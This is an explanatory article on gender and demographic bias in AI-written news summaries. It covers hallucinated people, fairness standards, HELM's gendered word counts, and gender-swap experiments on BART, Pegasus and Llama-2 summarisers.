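# Gender and demographic bias in AI-written summaries, and the part played by hallucinated detail

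## What it means for a summary to be biased

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarise news articles, phone messages, care records and collections of public comment, and many people read only the summary. Researchers studying demographic bias examine whether a summary leaves people out, or describes them in different words or with different details, because of their gender, race or other group. Much of this work deals with gender, partly because English marks it in pronouns and titles, which makes it easy to find and change in a text.

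The word "bias" has no settled meaning in research on language technology. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on the subject and found that even papers about the same task often used the word differently, and that many didn't explain why the behaviour they measured was harmful, or to whom. Anyone who calls a summary biased therefore has to say what an unbiased summary would look like and how people are harmed when a summary falls short of it.

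### How summarisers work, and where bias can enter

A summariser is any system that writes summaries, whether it was built for that task or is a general chat model asked to do it. Some summarisers are extractive, meaning they copy sentences from the source. *A Comprehensive Survey on Process-Oriented Automatic Text Summarization* (2024) describes a system that scores each sentence for importance, sorts the sentences by score, and takes as many from the top as will fit in the summary. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (2024) describes the same task as labelling each sentence 1 to keep it or 0 to leave it out.

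Abstractive summarisers write new sentences word by word, at each step picking a likely next word given the source and the summary so far. Language models normally work this way, so most AI-written summaries are now abstractive. Extractive output always overlaps with its source, as *Text Generation* (2024) notes, while abstractive systems often hallucinate. A hallucination is content in a summary that the source does not support, even if it is true.

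A model that makes up a story about a doctor must choose whether the doctor is a man or a woman, and its habits influence the choice, but when it summarises an article about a particular doctor, the article settles the matter. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2024) starts from the intuition that a source limits the people and facts available to the model, which might reduce how many new biases it can introduce, as long as it stays faithful to the source.

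A faithful summary can still be biased by what it leaves out. A forty-word summary of a six-hundred-word article omits nearly everything, so the summariser must decide what to keep, a process called content selection. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026), a study of summaries of life-story interviews, points out that people and models alike always make choices about inclusion and wording. Hallucination is a separate problem with separate remedies, because a more faithful model may still leave women out without stating anything false, and a model that selects people even-handedly may still add men who are not in the source.

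### Four faulty summaries of one article

Take an invented news item about an invented company:

> Halden Freight has named Daniel Marsh head of finance and Ruth Okafor head of operations. Marsh ran the lending division of a regional bank for six years. Okafor ran the depots of a rival carrier and cut its late deliveries by a third.

Here are four ways to get it wrong.

| Summary | Fault |
|---|---|
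| Halden Freight has named Daniel Marsh head of finance. | Okafor is missing. |
| Halden Freight has named Daniel Marsh and Ruth Okafor to senior posts, Peter Lang reports. | No Peter Lang appears in the article. |
| Halden Freight has named Daniel Marsh head of finance and Ruth Okafor its first female head of operations. | Nothing in the article supports "first female". |
| Halden Freight has hired Daniel Marsh, who ran a bank's lending division, and Ruth Okafor, who helped a carrier with its deliveries. | Okafor "ran" depots and "cut" delays; now she "helped". |

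An extractive summariser could produce only the summary without Okafor, by copying the article's opening sentence. The other three need new words.

Steen and Markert use "entity" for a person whom the source or the summary mentions. By their definition, a summariser has *inclusion bias* if an entity's apparent group changes the chance that the summary mentions them, other things being equal. Inclusion bias would make omissions like Okafor's more common, but this omission alone doesn't prove it. She comes after Marsh in the article, and a summariser that favours opening sentences would drop whoever came second. A researcher can test this by swapping the genders, so that Diana Marsh gets the finance job and Robert Okafor runs operations. If the summary now mentions Robert, gender may have caused Ruth's omission. If it omits him too, position in the text is the more likely reason. Even then,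 one article is too few, because inclusion bias is a difference in probabilities and shows only over many texts.

*Hallucination bias* concerns people whom the summariser invents. A name that the model could not have learned from the source, such as Peter Lang, is a hallucination even if a reporter of that name really wrote the piece. Inventing one man is an error, but it is evidence of bias only if the people a summariser invents belong to one group more often than another. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) extends the term to cover positions that a summary wrongly attributes to real speakers. Two studies that both report "hallucination bias" may therefore have counted different things.

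The "first female" summary is also a hallucination, but it adds no person, so it falls outside Steen and Markert's definition of hallucination bias. They treat such cases under *representation bias*, which a summariser has if it produces different summaries of similar content depending on which group the people in it belong to. In their example, they gave a BART summariser trained on BBC news two versions of a short notice about a new chief economist at a commodity exchange. BART wrote that the exchange had appointed a new chief economist when the notice named Roger Levin, but "its first female executive" when it named Melissa Levin.

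Softer wording is also representation bias if it depends on the person's group. "Helped a carrier with its deliveries" is vague but arguably not false, so a check for factual errors would have a hard time catching it. Rickman (2025) reports a real example in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. In summaries of care records that differed only in gender, Google's model Gemma used more direct language for men and played down women's needs more often than men's.

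Representation bias is the broadest of these categories. It covers details that appear for only one group, differences in how prominent a person is, and differences in the quality of the summary. Any summariser with inclusion bias also has representation bias by definition. But Steen and Markert treat representation bias as a warning sign rather than proof of harm, since some differences are harmless. For example, an English summary of Ruth Okafor's appointment may use "she" where a summary of Robert Okafor's uses "he".

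### Three standards of an unbiased summary

Calling a summary biased means comparing it with a standard. Researchers often use a *reference distribution*, the shares of each group that a study treats as unbiased. These can be equal shares for every group or the shares in the source. Another standard doesn't use shares, and counts a summariser as unbiased if it treats people the same when only their group changes.

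The two share-based standards give the same result for the Halden article because it names one man and one woman. They can differ when a source mentions one gender more than the other, and men get more mentions than women in both of the large news collections that Steen and Markert examined. For example, an article about a trade dispute might name six men and two women, while the summary has room for four people.

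**Equal shares** would mean two men and two women. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang and colleagues, 2022), a broad set of tests, uses this benchmark by default, though it allows others, to check whether a model's output erases or over-represents gender and racial groups. The case for equal shares is that a skewed record should not determine what people read next. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) argues that equal representation offsets historical bias and makes under-represented groups more visible, but it concerns made-up stories, which have no source to reflect accurately. For summaries, *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) derives the standard from the moral idea that society should redress undeserved inequalities, and applies it only if the groups' contributions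 are of comparable relevance.

Dash and colleagues were summarising tweets, and they checked that men's and women's tweets were of similar textual quality, so replacing one with another lost little. People in a news article are not interchangeable in that way. If the two women in the trade dispute are bystanders whom the reporter quoted once, giving men and women equal shares of the summary pushes out two of the people who caused the dispute. This problem is central to Steen and Markert's objection. They call equal shares a valid perspective, but say it requires the model to actively counteract the source, which conflicts with representing it faithfully and is likely to make the summary less useful.

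**Source shares** would mean three men and one woman, half of each group. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this standard "ratio fairness" and the equal-shares standard "equal fairness". They use source shares in their own tests, on the ground that a summary should compress the original while following its distribution, but they let users set a different target. Source shares only prevent a summariser from adding to the skew in its source. If the record under-reports women, a summariser can meet this standard perfectly and still pass the skew on to every reader.

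Dash and colleagues also describe a looser form of source shares, taken from American employment practice. A group suffers "adverse impact" if its selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. In the trade dispute, a summary with four men and no women fails this test. The equal-shares summary also fails, because it keeps both women but only a third of the men, so the men suffer adverse impact. On a source like this one, a summariser cannot satisfy both the 80% rule and equal shares.

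The **same treatment** standard doesn't require a summary to name a set number of men or women. If the four people who matter most in the dispute are men, a summary may name only those four, as long as the summariser would have named the same four had they been women. Researchers test for this with gender-swapped pairs, two versions of one text that differ only in the gender of the people described. Steen and Markert describe the idea behind this standard as equality of opportunity, as opposed to equality of outcome. *HALF* (2025), a later collection of fairness tests, reuses their news benchmark. By its criteria, an unbiased model should name the person and add no unrelated gendered content.

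Testing for same treatment isolates what the summariser does from what the source already contained. Totals cannot do that reliably, because a summariser that dropped the woman from half its articles and the man from the other half would appear balanced overall while treating people unequally every time. However, Liang and colleagues caution that an altered text still derives from one group's data, so swapping genders misses unfairness that arises when real texts about different groups differ in more complicated ways. For example, changing Daniel Marsh to Diana does not produce the article a newspaper would have written about Diana. Same treatment is also the wrong standard where gender is part of the story, as in a report on a sex-discrimination claim.

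Researchers have not settled on one standard. Steen and Markert use all three in one paper: source shares for counts of gendered words, same treatment for the people and wording in a summary, and equal shares for invented people, who have no counterpart in the source. They add that their definitions are not universal and assume the reader wants a summary to reflect the source, including its biases. Dash and colleagues decline to rank the standards and expect different uses to need different ones. Readers seem to agree. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) asked six people to judge summaries of political tweets, and their grounds for calling a summary fair varied with the topic. Sometimes the balance of groups mattered, and sometimes the balance of opinions.

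The choice of standard can change whether a summary is judged biased. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) compares a standard based on each side's share of the source material with one of equal coverage, under which a summary should include the same proportion of each side's distinct opinions. The same models got very different results under the two standards.

### Two kinds of harm

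Fairness research usually distinguishes allocative from representational harm. Allocative (or "allocational") harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups. The usual examples are credit and jobs, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh et al., 2022) adds services. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a demeaning, stereotyped or less favourable way, or fails to acknowledge that it exists.

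A summary can lead to allocative harm through the decisions people base on it. If a social worker relies on a care-record summary that plays down a woman's needs, the woman may get less help than a man with the same needs. Researchers usually infer this loss of help rather than observe it. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

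Visibility is harder to classify. Steen and Markert class inclusion bias as allocative, because people who get their news through summaries will see less of the group that the summariser leaves out. Dash and colleagues make a similar comparison with search engines, where the top results get most of the attention. Blodgett and colleagues, however, count language that misrepresents groups' shares of the population as a representational harm. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) follows a scheme by the researcher Kate Crawford that also lists under-representation as a representational harm. The dispute is over whether attention counts as a resource that a summary distributes. Ruth Okafor's omission could be given either label, so the label is a poor guide to what a study measured.

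Representational harm is easier to see in the "first female" summary, which presents a woman in a senior post as an exception. Such harm does not require a false statement. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of software that labels photographs, discusses systems that tend to tag men with professions and women with their appearance. Each tag may be correct, but the pattern still reinforces a stereotype. Summaries of life stories can also harm one identifiable person. Subbiah and colleagues describe a Black interviewee who spoke of growing up with few positive encounters with white people; a model's summary turned this into "hatred for white people".

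Fixing one representational harm can cause another. The simplest way to prevent unsupported "first female" remarks would be to leave gender out of summaries altogether, but that would also lose relevant information. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a photograph of suffragists marching, tagged "people", "walking" and "street". All three tags are accurate, but they omit the reason for the march.

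## Counting gendered words in summaries of real news

The simplest way to look for gender bias in summaries is to count words such as "he" and "she". *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) did this in 2022 for 30 language models, as one small part of a benchmark from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The models summarised articles from CNN/DM, a collection of news from CNN and the Daily Mail, and XSum, a collection of news from the BBC. Researchers commonly use both collections to train and test summarisers.

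Counting words needs no human judges and no software to work out who is who in a text, so it is easy to do for thousands of summaries. But the results are hard to interpret because the articles themselves mention men more often than women.

### How the score works

HELM uses a list of 20 male words and another of 20 female words. They are pronouns ("he", "herself"), family terms ("father", "nieces") and general words ("man", "girls", "female"). The lists contain no first names, titles such as "Mr" or "Ms", or gendered job titles such as "chairman". The female list has "femen" where the male list has "males". Steen and Markert think this is probably a mistake, but they kept it when they reused the lists so that their results would be comparable.

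The researchers add up the words from each list across all of a model's summaries, then divide by the total to get the male and female shares. The bias score is the *total variation distance* between these shares and the reference distribution:

score = ½ × ( |male share − reference male share| + |female share − reference female share| )

The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference. With two groups, the two differences are always the same size, so the score equals the gap between the observed and expected male share. HELM's reference is an even split, so a score of 0 means equal numbers of male and female words, and the maximum of 0.5 means that every gendered word came from one list.

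HELM's example uses four short texts, three of them about a mathematician. Together they contain five male words ("his" twice, "he", "father" and "son") and two female words ("her" and "daughter"). The male share is 5/7, or 0.714, and the score is 0.214.

The score does not show whether male or female words are more common, so summaries with 70% male words and summaries with 70% female words both score 0.20. It also does not reflect how many listed words were found. If a model's summaries contained a single "he" and no other listed word, the model would get the maximum score.

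Small counts are a practical problem for HELM's race score, which uses the same formula with lists of common White, Hispanic and Asian surnames, but has no list for Black people. On a question-answering test about stories, all but three models scored 0.667, the maximum with three groups. The HELM team still expected the underlying effect to be fairly weak, because the models rarely used any of the listed surnames.

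HELM's second measure is for stereotypes. It counts gendered words only in texts that contain a particular job or adjective, scores each term separately, and averages the scores. In the illustration, the texts that mention a mathematician contain three male words and one female word, so "mathematician" scores 0.25. A gendered word counts if it appears anywhere in the same text as the term. If a summary describes a nurse who treated a man and his son, all three male words count towards "nurse", even if the nurse is a woman.

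### HELM's results and its present status

All the models got very similar stereotype scores for their news summaries, especially on CNN/DM. The HELM team suggested that controlling for bias in the source articles might separate the models' own tendencies from those of the data.

The plain counts of male and female words varied more from model to model, but without a consistent pattern. YaLM, a model from the Russian company Yandex, had the highest gender score on CNN/DM and one of the lowest on XSum, so its measured bias relative to other models depended on which collection of news was used.

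YaLM also had the highest race score on both collections. On CNN/DM it scored 0.651, compared with 0.399 for the next model, GPT-J. YaLM's score is close to the maximum and means that about 98% of the listed surnames came from one group, but it does not show how many surnames that was.

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, renamed the benchmark that produced these results "HELM Classic" and introduced a smaller successor that tests only capabilities and has no summarisation task. Stanford CRFM moved its safety tests to a separate benchmark, *HELM Safety* (2024). It tests for social bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups (Stanford AIMS Lab, *BBQ*), and doesn't count words in summaries.

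HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the existing leaderboards stay available but will get no new evaluations. The software still includes bias metrics, so anyone can run the count on a newer model. Other benchmarks have borrowed the count, including *CLEVA* (2023), a platform for evaluating Chinese language models, which adopted both of HELM's measures.

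### Why the source articles matter

Suppose 70% of the gendered words in a set of summaries are male. The set scores 0.20 against equal shares, which looks like a substantial bias towards men. But if 74% of the gendered words in the source articles were male, the summariser slightly reduced the male share, and the set scores 0.04 against the source. If 62% were male, the summariser increased that share, and the set scores 0.08.

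Those two source figures come from Steen and Markert, who ran HELM's word lists over the articles themselves and found that male words made up 62% of the gendered words in CNN/DM and 74% in XSum. (A table in the same paper puts the female share in CNN/DM at 34%, which would make the male share 66%, but the paper's other results fit 62%.) Measured against equal shares, a summariser that reproduced these shares exactly would score 0.12 on CNN/DM and 0.24 on XSum, even though it added no bias of its own.

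News in general has a similar skew. The Global Media Monitoring Project (2025) found that women are 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in print and broadcast news. That share has risen by nine percentage points since the project began tracking it in 1995, but by only two in the second half of that period. Women's share is slightly higher online, at 29%, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Gender equality in global news media stalls at 26% representation*. The project's full report (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025, in *Who Makes the News?*) draws on monitoring teams in 94 countries, so the skew is not limited to the British and American outlets in the two collections.

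Women's share of the gendered words in XSum is also 26%, but that is a coincidence. The monitoring project counts people, while the word lists count mentions. A woman whom an article calls "she" ten times adds one to the project's count and ten to the word-list count.

Steen and Markert's word-based measure of inclusion bias uses HELM's formula with the source's shares as the reference instead of half and half. They show that this change isn't enough for a fair comparison, because articles about men and articles about women also differ in subject.

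The researchers divided each collection into articles with more male words and articles with more female words, then looked for other words that were much more common in one group. They measured each difference with a z-score, which compares the size of the difference with the variation expected from chance. A z-score above about 2 usually counts as significant. In CNN/DM, "league" and "season" both scored about 34 for the male group, and "club", "game" and "team" scored slightly lower. "Baby" and "husband" scored above 30 for the female group.

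XSum showed the same division, with "league" and "season" more common in the male group and "children" and "parents" more common in the female group. Brackets were also more common in the male group, because sports reporters use them for results. Steen and Markert had replaced pairs such as "mother" and "father" with a shared marker so that the comparison would not just reflect the gender of the people in the articles. The mother/father marker was still much more common in the female group.

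So a summariser could change the balance of gendered words without responding to gender, just by treating sport differently from family news.

### Four artificial summarisers

Steen and Markert tested the measure on four simple summarisers whose behaviour they knew in advance. All four copy sentences from the article:

- **Random** picks three sentences at random.
- **Lead** takes the first three sentences.
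- **Topic** picks sentences at random, but takes six from a sport article, one from a family article and three from any other.
- **Sexist** takes the three sentences with the most male words from a sport article and the three with the most female words from a family article. It picks at random from other articles.

To classify an article, the researchers counted a few telltale words, such as "league" and "team" for sport or "wife" and "baby" for family, and chose the topic with the larger count. They describe this method as deliberately artificial. They used it to create summarisers with known faults, which didn't require a realistic topic classifier.

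Sexist is the only one of the four that chooses sentences by gender. Random and Lead ignore what a sentence is about. Lead could still shift the gender balance if women tended to appear late in articles, but in these collections the opening sentences have almost the same balance as the full articles. Topic responds to an article's subject, but chooses sentences within the article without regard to gender. A good measure of gender bias should therefore give Sexist the worst score.

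The table gives results for about 11,000 articles from each collection. The male shares are calculated from the scores beside them, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Summariser | CNN/DM: male share | Score against equal shares | Score against source | XSum: male share | Score against equal shares | Score against source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65% | 0.15 | 0.02 | 74% | 0.24 | 0.00 |
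| Lead | 62% | 0.12 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Topic | 76% | 0.26 | 0.14 | 79% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Sexist | 52% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Sexist gets the best score on both collections when the standard is equal shares. On CNN/DM it scores 0.02, close to perfect, while choosing sentences at random scores 0.15.

The reason is that Sexist's two biases have opposite effects on the total. In CNN/DM's sport articles only 14% of the gendered words are female, so removing all of them would raise the male share by just 14 percentage points. In family articles 49% are female, so the female share can rise by up to 51 points. When the counts are pooled, the extra female words in family summaries outnumber those missing from sport summaries, and the total comes out near half and half. Even so, the family summaries have a higher share of female words, and the sport summaries a higher share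 of male words, than the original articles.

The cancelling is weaker on XSum because it has fewer family articles than sport articles (2,330 against 3,712), and only 36% of the gendered words in those family articles are female. Sexist's summaries of XSum have 70% male words, the same figure as in the worked example above. Although Sexist was built to stereotype, its score of 0.04 against the source might be read as showing little or no bias.

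Using the source as the reference fixes part of the problem. Random and Lead drop to between 0.00 and 0.02, as they should, since neither favours anyone. But Topic still scores worse than Sexist, at 0.14 against 0.10 on CNN/DM and 0.05 against 0.04 on XSum. Topic takes six times as many sentences from a sport article as from a family article, so the men in sport articles make up more of the total. Steen and Markert conclude that even the corrected score does not reflect how biased the summarisers are.

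Topic's bad score has some merit. Topic raised the male share of gendered words in CNN/DM from 62% to 76%, and its readers would see fewer mentions of women. Someone who cares mainly about women's visibility could reasonably object to that, whatever the cause. But the increase comes from the amount of space Topic gives to sport, not from a preference for men, so the remedy would be to reduce that space.

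Scoring sport and family articles separately would distinguish the two summarisers. Topic's shares would match the source within each subject, while Sexist's would be too male in one and too female in the other. This works here because Steen and Markert built in the fault themselves and know which subjects to check. With a real summariser, the bias might appear in crime, business or a subject nobody thought to check. Steen and Markert reject selecting a balanced subset of existing articles because the researcher would likewise have to know beforehand which biases the articles contain.

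### Faults that word counts miss

Word lists can also miss faults in a single summary. Three of the four faulty summaries of the Halden Freight article in the previous section contain no word from HELM's lists, because they refer to people by name. One leaves out Ruth Okafor, one includes the invented Peter Lang, and one describes Okafor as merely having "helped". Correcting these faults would not change the count.

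The remaining summary adds the unsupported words "first female". "Female" is on the list, so this invented and stereotyped remark counts as a mention of women. In a collection with more male words than female ones, it would improve the summariser's score. The HELM team acknowledged that such counts can be brittle and that writers may mark gender unevenly, for instance by specifying "female nurse" more or less often than "male nurse".

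A longer word list would catch more mentions, but the counts would still mix different causes. A "he" in a summary may refer to a man in the article or to one the model made up. The number of female words may fall because the model dropped a woman, or because it kept her and used her surname instead of "she".

Counts on real news are still useful for describing what readers get. If 62% of the gendered words in a set of articles are male and 76% of those in the summaries are, the summaries have made men more prominent, and someone should find out why. Topic and Sexist show that the score alone can't identify the cause, because a high score may come from the choice of subjects, and two biases may cancel out to give a low one. Researchers use gender-swapped pairs to isolate the effect of gender.

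## Experiments that swap the gender of people in news articles

To learn how a summariser responds to gender, researchers need articles that differ only in gender. One option is to have a language model write them, as Hannah Brown and Reza Shokri did in *How (Un)Fair is Text Summarization?* (2023). According to Steen and Markert, Brown and Shokri tested summarisers on documents written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured gender bias with word embeddings. These represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so a researcher can calculate how closely a text's vocabulary is associated with men or with women. Brown and Shokri found that the summaries over-represented men.

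Steen and Markert avoid machine-written articles because language models have biases of their own. If GPT-2 tends to give men the leading roles, a summariser that keeps the leading characters will mention more men even if it ignores gender. Steen and Markert also think hallucination may explain the excess of men that Brown and Shokri saw. In their own tests, the summarisers chose evenly between the men and women in an article, but most of the people the summarisers invented were men.

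### How to build a swapped article

Steen and Markert make as few changes as they can to real news articles. They take the articles from OntoNotes, a collection in which human annotators have marked every name and linked all the words that refer to the same person. Its news section comes from the Wall Street Journal and the Chinese agency Xinhua. Software can also link these words, but its mistakes may depend on gender. The researchers kept the 683 articles that mention at least one person with a first name, a gendered pronoun or a title.

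For each person in an article, a program then does the following:

1. It gathers all the mentions of that person and works out which word is the first name and which the last name.
2. It assigns the person a gender and picks a new first name from the most common ones in the 1990 US census.
3. It replaces the first name, the pronouns and any title, such as "Mr" or "Lady", and leaves the last name and everything else alone.

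The program makes 20 versions of each article, which gives 13,660 inputs. It does this twice, to build two sets for different purposes.

In the **mixed set**, half the people in each article are men and half are women. Each version is paired with another in which everyone's gender is swapped, so position in the text affects both genders equally. For example, the Halden Freight article from the first section would name Daniel Marsh and Ruth Okafor in one version, and Diana Marsh and Robert Okafor in the other. Because a summary of any of these articles could include both men and women, the set suits a test of who gets mentioned.

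In the **single-gender set**, everyone in an article has the same gender. Ten versions would be about two men named Marsh and Okafor, with first names such as Daniel and Robert, and ten would be about two women. If the summaries of the male and female versions differ systematically, gender must be the reason.

### Who gets mentioned

The score for inclusion bias uses odds. If a summariser mentions a share *p* of the men in its sources, the odds that it mentions a man are *p* / (1 − *p*). The score divides the higher odds by the lower and subtracts 1:

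score = (odds for the group mentioned more often ÷ odds for the other group) − 1

Suppose the articles contain 600 men and 600 women, and the summaries mention 120 of the men and 100 of the women. The odds of being mentioned are 120 to 480 for men, or 0.25, and 100 to 500 for women, or 0.20. The ratio of these odds is 1.25, so the score is 0.25. The score is 0 under equal treatment and has no upper limit.

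The score makes it easier to compare summarisers that name very different numbers of people, though a plain difference in percentages would be easier to read. In these tests the largest Llama-2 model named 1.79 people per summary on average, and the version of Pegasus trained on BBC news named 0.22. If a summariser mentions 40% of men and 38% of women, the gap of two percentage points matters little, and the score is 0.09. If it mentions 4% of men and 2% of women, men are twice as likely to appear, and the score is 1.04.

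To identify the people in a summary, the researchers extract names with software and match them to the article by last name. They checked 140 summaries by hand and found that two of the 208 matches were wrong.

They tested seven summarisers. Four are purpose-built models, with BART and Pegasus each trained in one version on CNN/DM and in another on XSum. The other three are Meta's Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers calculated by rescoring many random resamples of the articles.

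| Summariser | People named per summary | Inclusion score | 95% interval | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (CNN/DM) | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.21 |
| BART (XSum) | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Pegasus (CNN/DM) | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Pegasus (XSum) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2 chat 7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 chat 13B | 1.55 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.09 |
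| Llama-2 chat 70B | 1.79 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.07 |

The inclusion scores are all close to zero. Even at the highest score, 0.04, a summariser that mentioned 20% of the people of one gender would mention 20.6% of the other. The intervals for Llama-2 13B and one version of Pegasus exclude zero, so those two may have a slight bias. But the score always uses the higher odds as the numerator, so it can't go below zero, and chance alone will usually push an unbiased summariser's score a little above it.

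The evidence is weaker for the two XSum summarisers. They write a single short sentence and rarely name anyone, and many of the people they name are invented. With so few mentions, the data can't rule out a score of 0.11 for BART or 0.08 for Pegasus.

Steen and Markert also ran HELM's word lists on the same summaries, a fair comparison because the articles are balanced by design. The scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.07, and Llama-2 13B again scored highest. In the first version of the study, *Investigating Gender Bias in News Summarization* (2023), they had tested only the two smaller Llama-2 models and wondered whether more capable models might be slightly more biased. The 70B model, added later, scored 0.04, the same as the 7B model, so size doesn't seem to explain the difference.

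### Whether a summary reveals the gender of its source

Steen and Markert measure representation bias by asking whether one can tell from a summary if the source was about men or women, once the obvious clues are removed. They call this *distinguishability*.

First they replace every name in the summaries with a marker and every pronoun with "they" or "them". Then they take each summary and calculate its average similarity to the other summaries of the same article with the same gender, and to those with the opposite gender. If it is more similar to its own group, it counts as distinguishable. The score rescales the result so that guessing gives 0:

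score = 2 × (share of summaries that are distinguishable) − 1

Suppose 13 of the 20 Halden summaries are closer to their own group. The article's score would be 2 × 0.65 − 1, or 0.30. If gender made no difference, about 10 would be closer to their own group by chance, and the score would be near 0.

The researchers measured similarity in two ways, by comparing word counts and by comparing embeddings of the whole summary, which are meant to capture meaning as well as wording. Both gave nearly the same results, from 0.04 for Llama-2 7B to 0.24 for BART trained on XSum. The table shows the word-count scores. A score of 0.24 means the method picked the right gender for 62% of summaries, and 0.04 means 52%. BART's summaries therefore depend moderately on gender, and the chat models' summaries depend on it much less.

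Part of that gap may come from the test setup. Steen and Markert picked one of ten prompts at random for each Llama-2 summary, while BART and Pegasus take no prompt. Different prompts produce different summaries of the same text, and this variation can hide small effects of gender.

Distinguishability shows that summaries differ, but not whether either group is treated worse. To test whether summaries were poorer for one gender, Steen and Markert had GPT-3.5 rate how well each summary picked out the important content, on a scale from one to five. The largest gap was for BART trained on XSum, whose summaries averaged 4.37 for women and 4.30 for men. For the other models the gap was 0.01 or less. Because GPT-3.5 may also be biased, the researchers read the summaries of the articles where men's and women's versions differed most. In the first version of their paper, they reported that, apart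 from BART's "first female" remarks, the differences were mostly subtle and unsystematic changes in which facts the summary kept.

That finding narrows the claim that content selection is unbiased, because the inclusion score measures only which people a summary mentions. Changing a person's gender can still change which facts about the story the summary includes, although the researchers saw no pattern that favoured men or women.

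### Checks on the method

A score near zero could also mean that the test is not sensitive enough to detect bias. To rule this out, Steen and Markert deliberately made a summariser biased by adding a sentence to Llama-2 13B's prompt that asked it to focus particularly on women. Its inclusion score rose from 0.04 to 0.71. At that level, a summariser that mentioned 20% of the men would mention about 30% of the women. The word-list score rose from 0.07 to 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5. The method can clearly detect a strong bias, but the confidence intervals are a better guide to what weaker biases it could have missed.

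Another worry is that swapped articles may read oddly, which could change how summarisers behave. GPT-3.5 rated the summaries of swapped and original articles about equally for six of the seven models. The exception was Llama-2 7B, whose average rating fell from 3.85 to 3.50. Its ratings varied so widely, however, that Steen and Markert don't consider the drop meaningful.

Last names stay the same in the swapped articles, so the model could associate a famous surname with the real person. The researchers repeated the test with new last names, and the inclusion scores were still between 0.01 and 0.05.

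The program also leaves gendered nouns unchanged, which produces phrases such as "Chairman Diane Sasser". Steen and Markert corrected these by hand in 100 articles and ran the tests again. They report no significant effect on their measures. Inclusion scores barely changed, but distinguishability rose for most models, and for Llama-2 70B it went from 0.10 to 0.26, with intervals that don't overlap. This is probably because the researchers hide only names and pronouns before comparing summaries, so an accurate summary that repeats "chairwoman" from the corrected article still reveals the person's gender.

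### The same test for race

The method works for any group that names can signal. Steen and Markert repeated it with names that Americans stereotypically associate with Black or white people, this time changing both first and last names and assigning gender at random. They had few names to draw on, so they could use only 612 of the articles.

Six of the seven summarisers had inclusion scores between 0.01 and 0.04. BART trained on XSum scored 0.17, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29, because it mentioned people with Black-associated names more often than people with white-associated names. If it mentioned 5% of the people with white-associated names in its sources, a score of 0.17 would mean that it mentioned 5.8% of those with Black-associated names. The gap is small in percentage points because this summariser names so few people.

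The researchers then combined race and gender. BART's score was highest, at 0.24, when the Black-coded people were women and the white-coded people were men. It was 0.19 with the genders reversed, and 0.11 or 0.12 when everyone had the same gender. These differences could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no firm evidence that race and gender interact.

BART's result doesn't mean that its summaries served Black people better overall. Their average quality rating was slightly lower for articles with Black-associated names (4.22) than for those with white-associated names (4.33), although Steen and Markert don't count the gap as significant. They did not test whether the people summarisers invent are more often white or Black, because that would have meant building a classifier that guesses race from names.

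### How far the result reaches

In tests of seven summarisers on one kind of text, a person's gender had little or no effect on whether the summary mentioned them. Steen and Markert worry that readers will take this to mean the models are generally safe to use, and they give reasons to doubt that the result would hold elsewhere.

Most importantly, news is easy to summarise. Reporters put the main facts first, so a summariser can do well by favouring the opening sentences, whoever appears in them. Gender could matter more when importance is harder to judge, as in a long report, a rambling interview or a set of articles about the same event.

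Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, studied the last of these. They gave 13 newer models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families sets of articles about one event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Changing the order of the articles had no significant effect on the quality or fairness of the summaries, which suggests that the models weren't simply favouring whichever article came first. However, the summaries consistently under-represented centrist views. Because the study was about political balance, it measured how many of the names in the sources a summary kept but didn't compare men with women. Its results therefore don't show whether gender matters in summaries of several articles.

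The age of the models is another limit, since Llama-2 dates from 2023 and BART and Pegasus are older. *HALF* has since run later models on the same articles, using one male and one female version of each instead of 20 versions. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 70 texts of about 120 words, each presenting a request, such as a loan or visa application, with arguments for and against. They varied the applicant's gender, age and cultural background in English and Dutch, which produced 176,400 prompts for summaries.

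Huijzer and Chen measured bias in summaries by its effect on decisions. After the model summarised a request, a program hid all the words that revealed the applicant's group, and the model then decided from the masked summary whether to approve the request. If the summaries had left out one group's good points more often, that group's approval rate should have been lower. Huijzer and Chen found minimal evidence of bias, apart from some differences by age in GPT-3.5's English summaries. When the same models decided directly from the full text, with the applicant's group visible, they favoured women, younger people and some backgrounds, including African-American.

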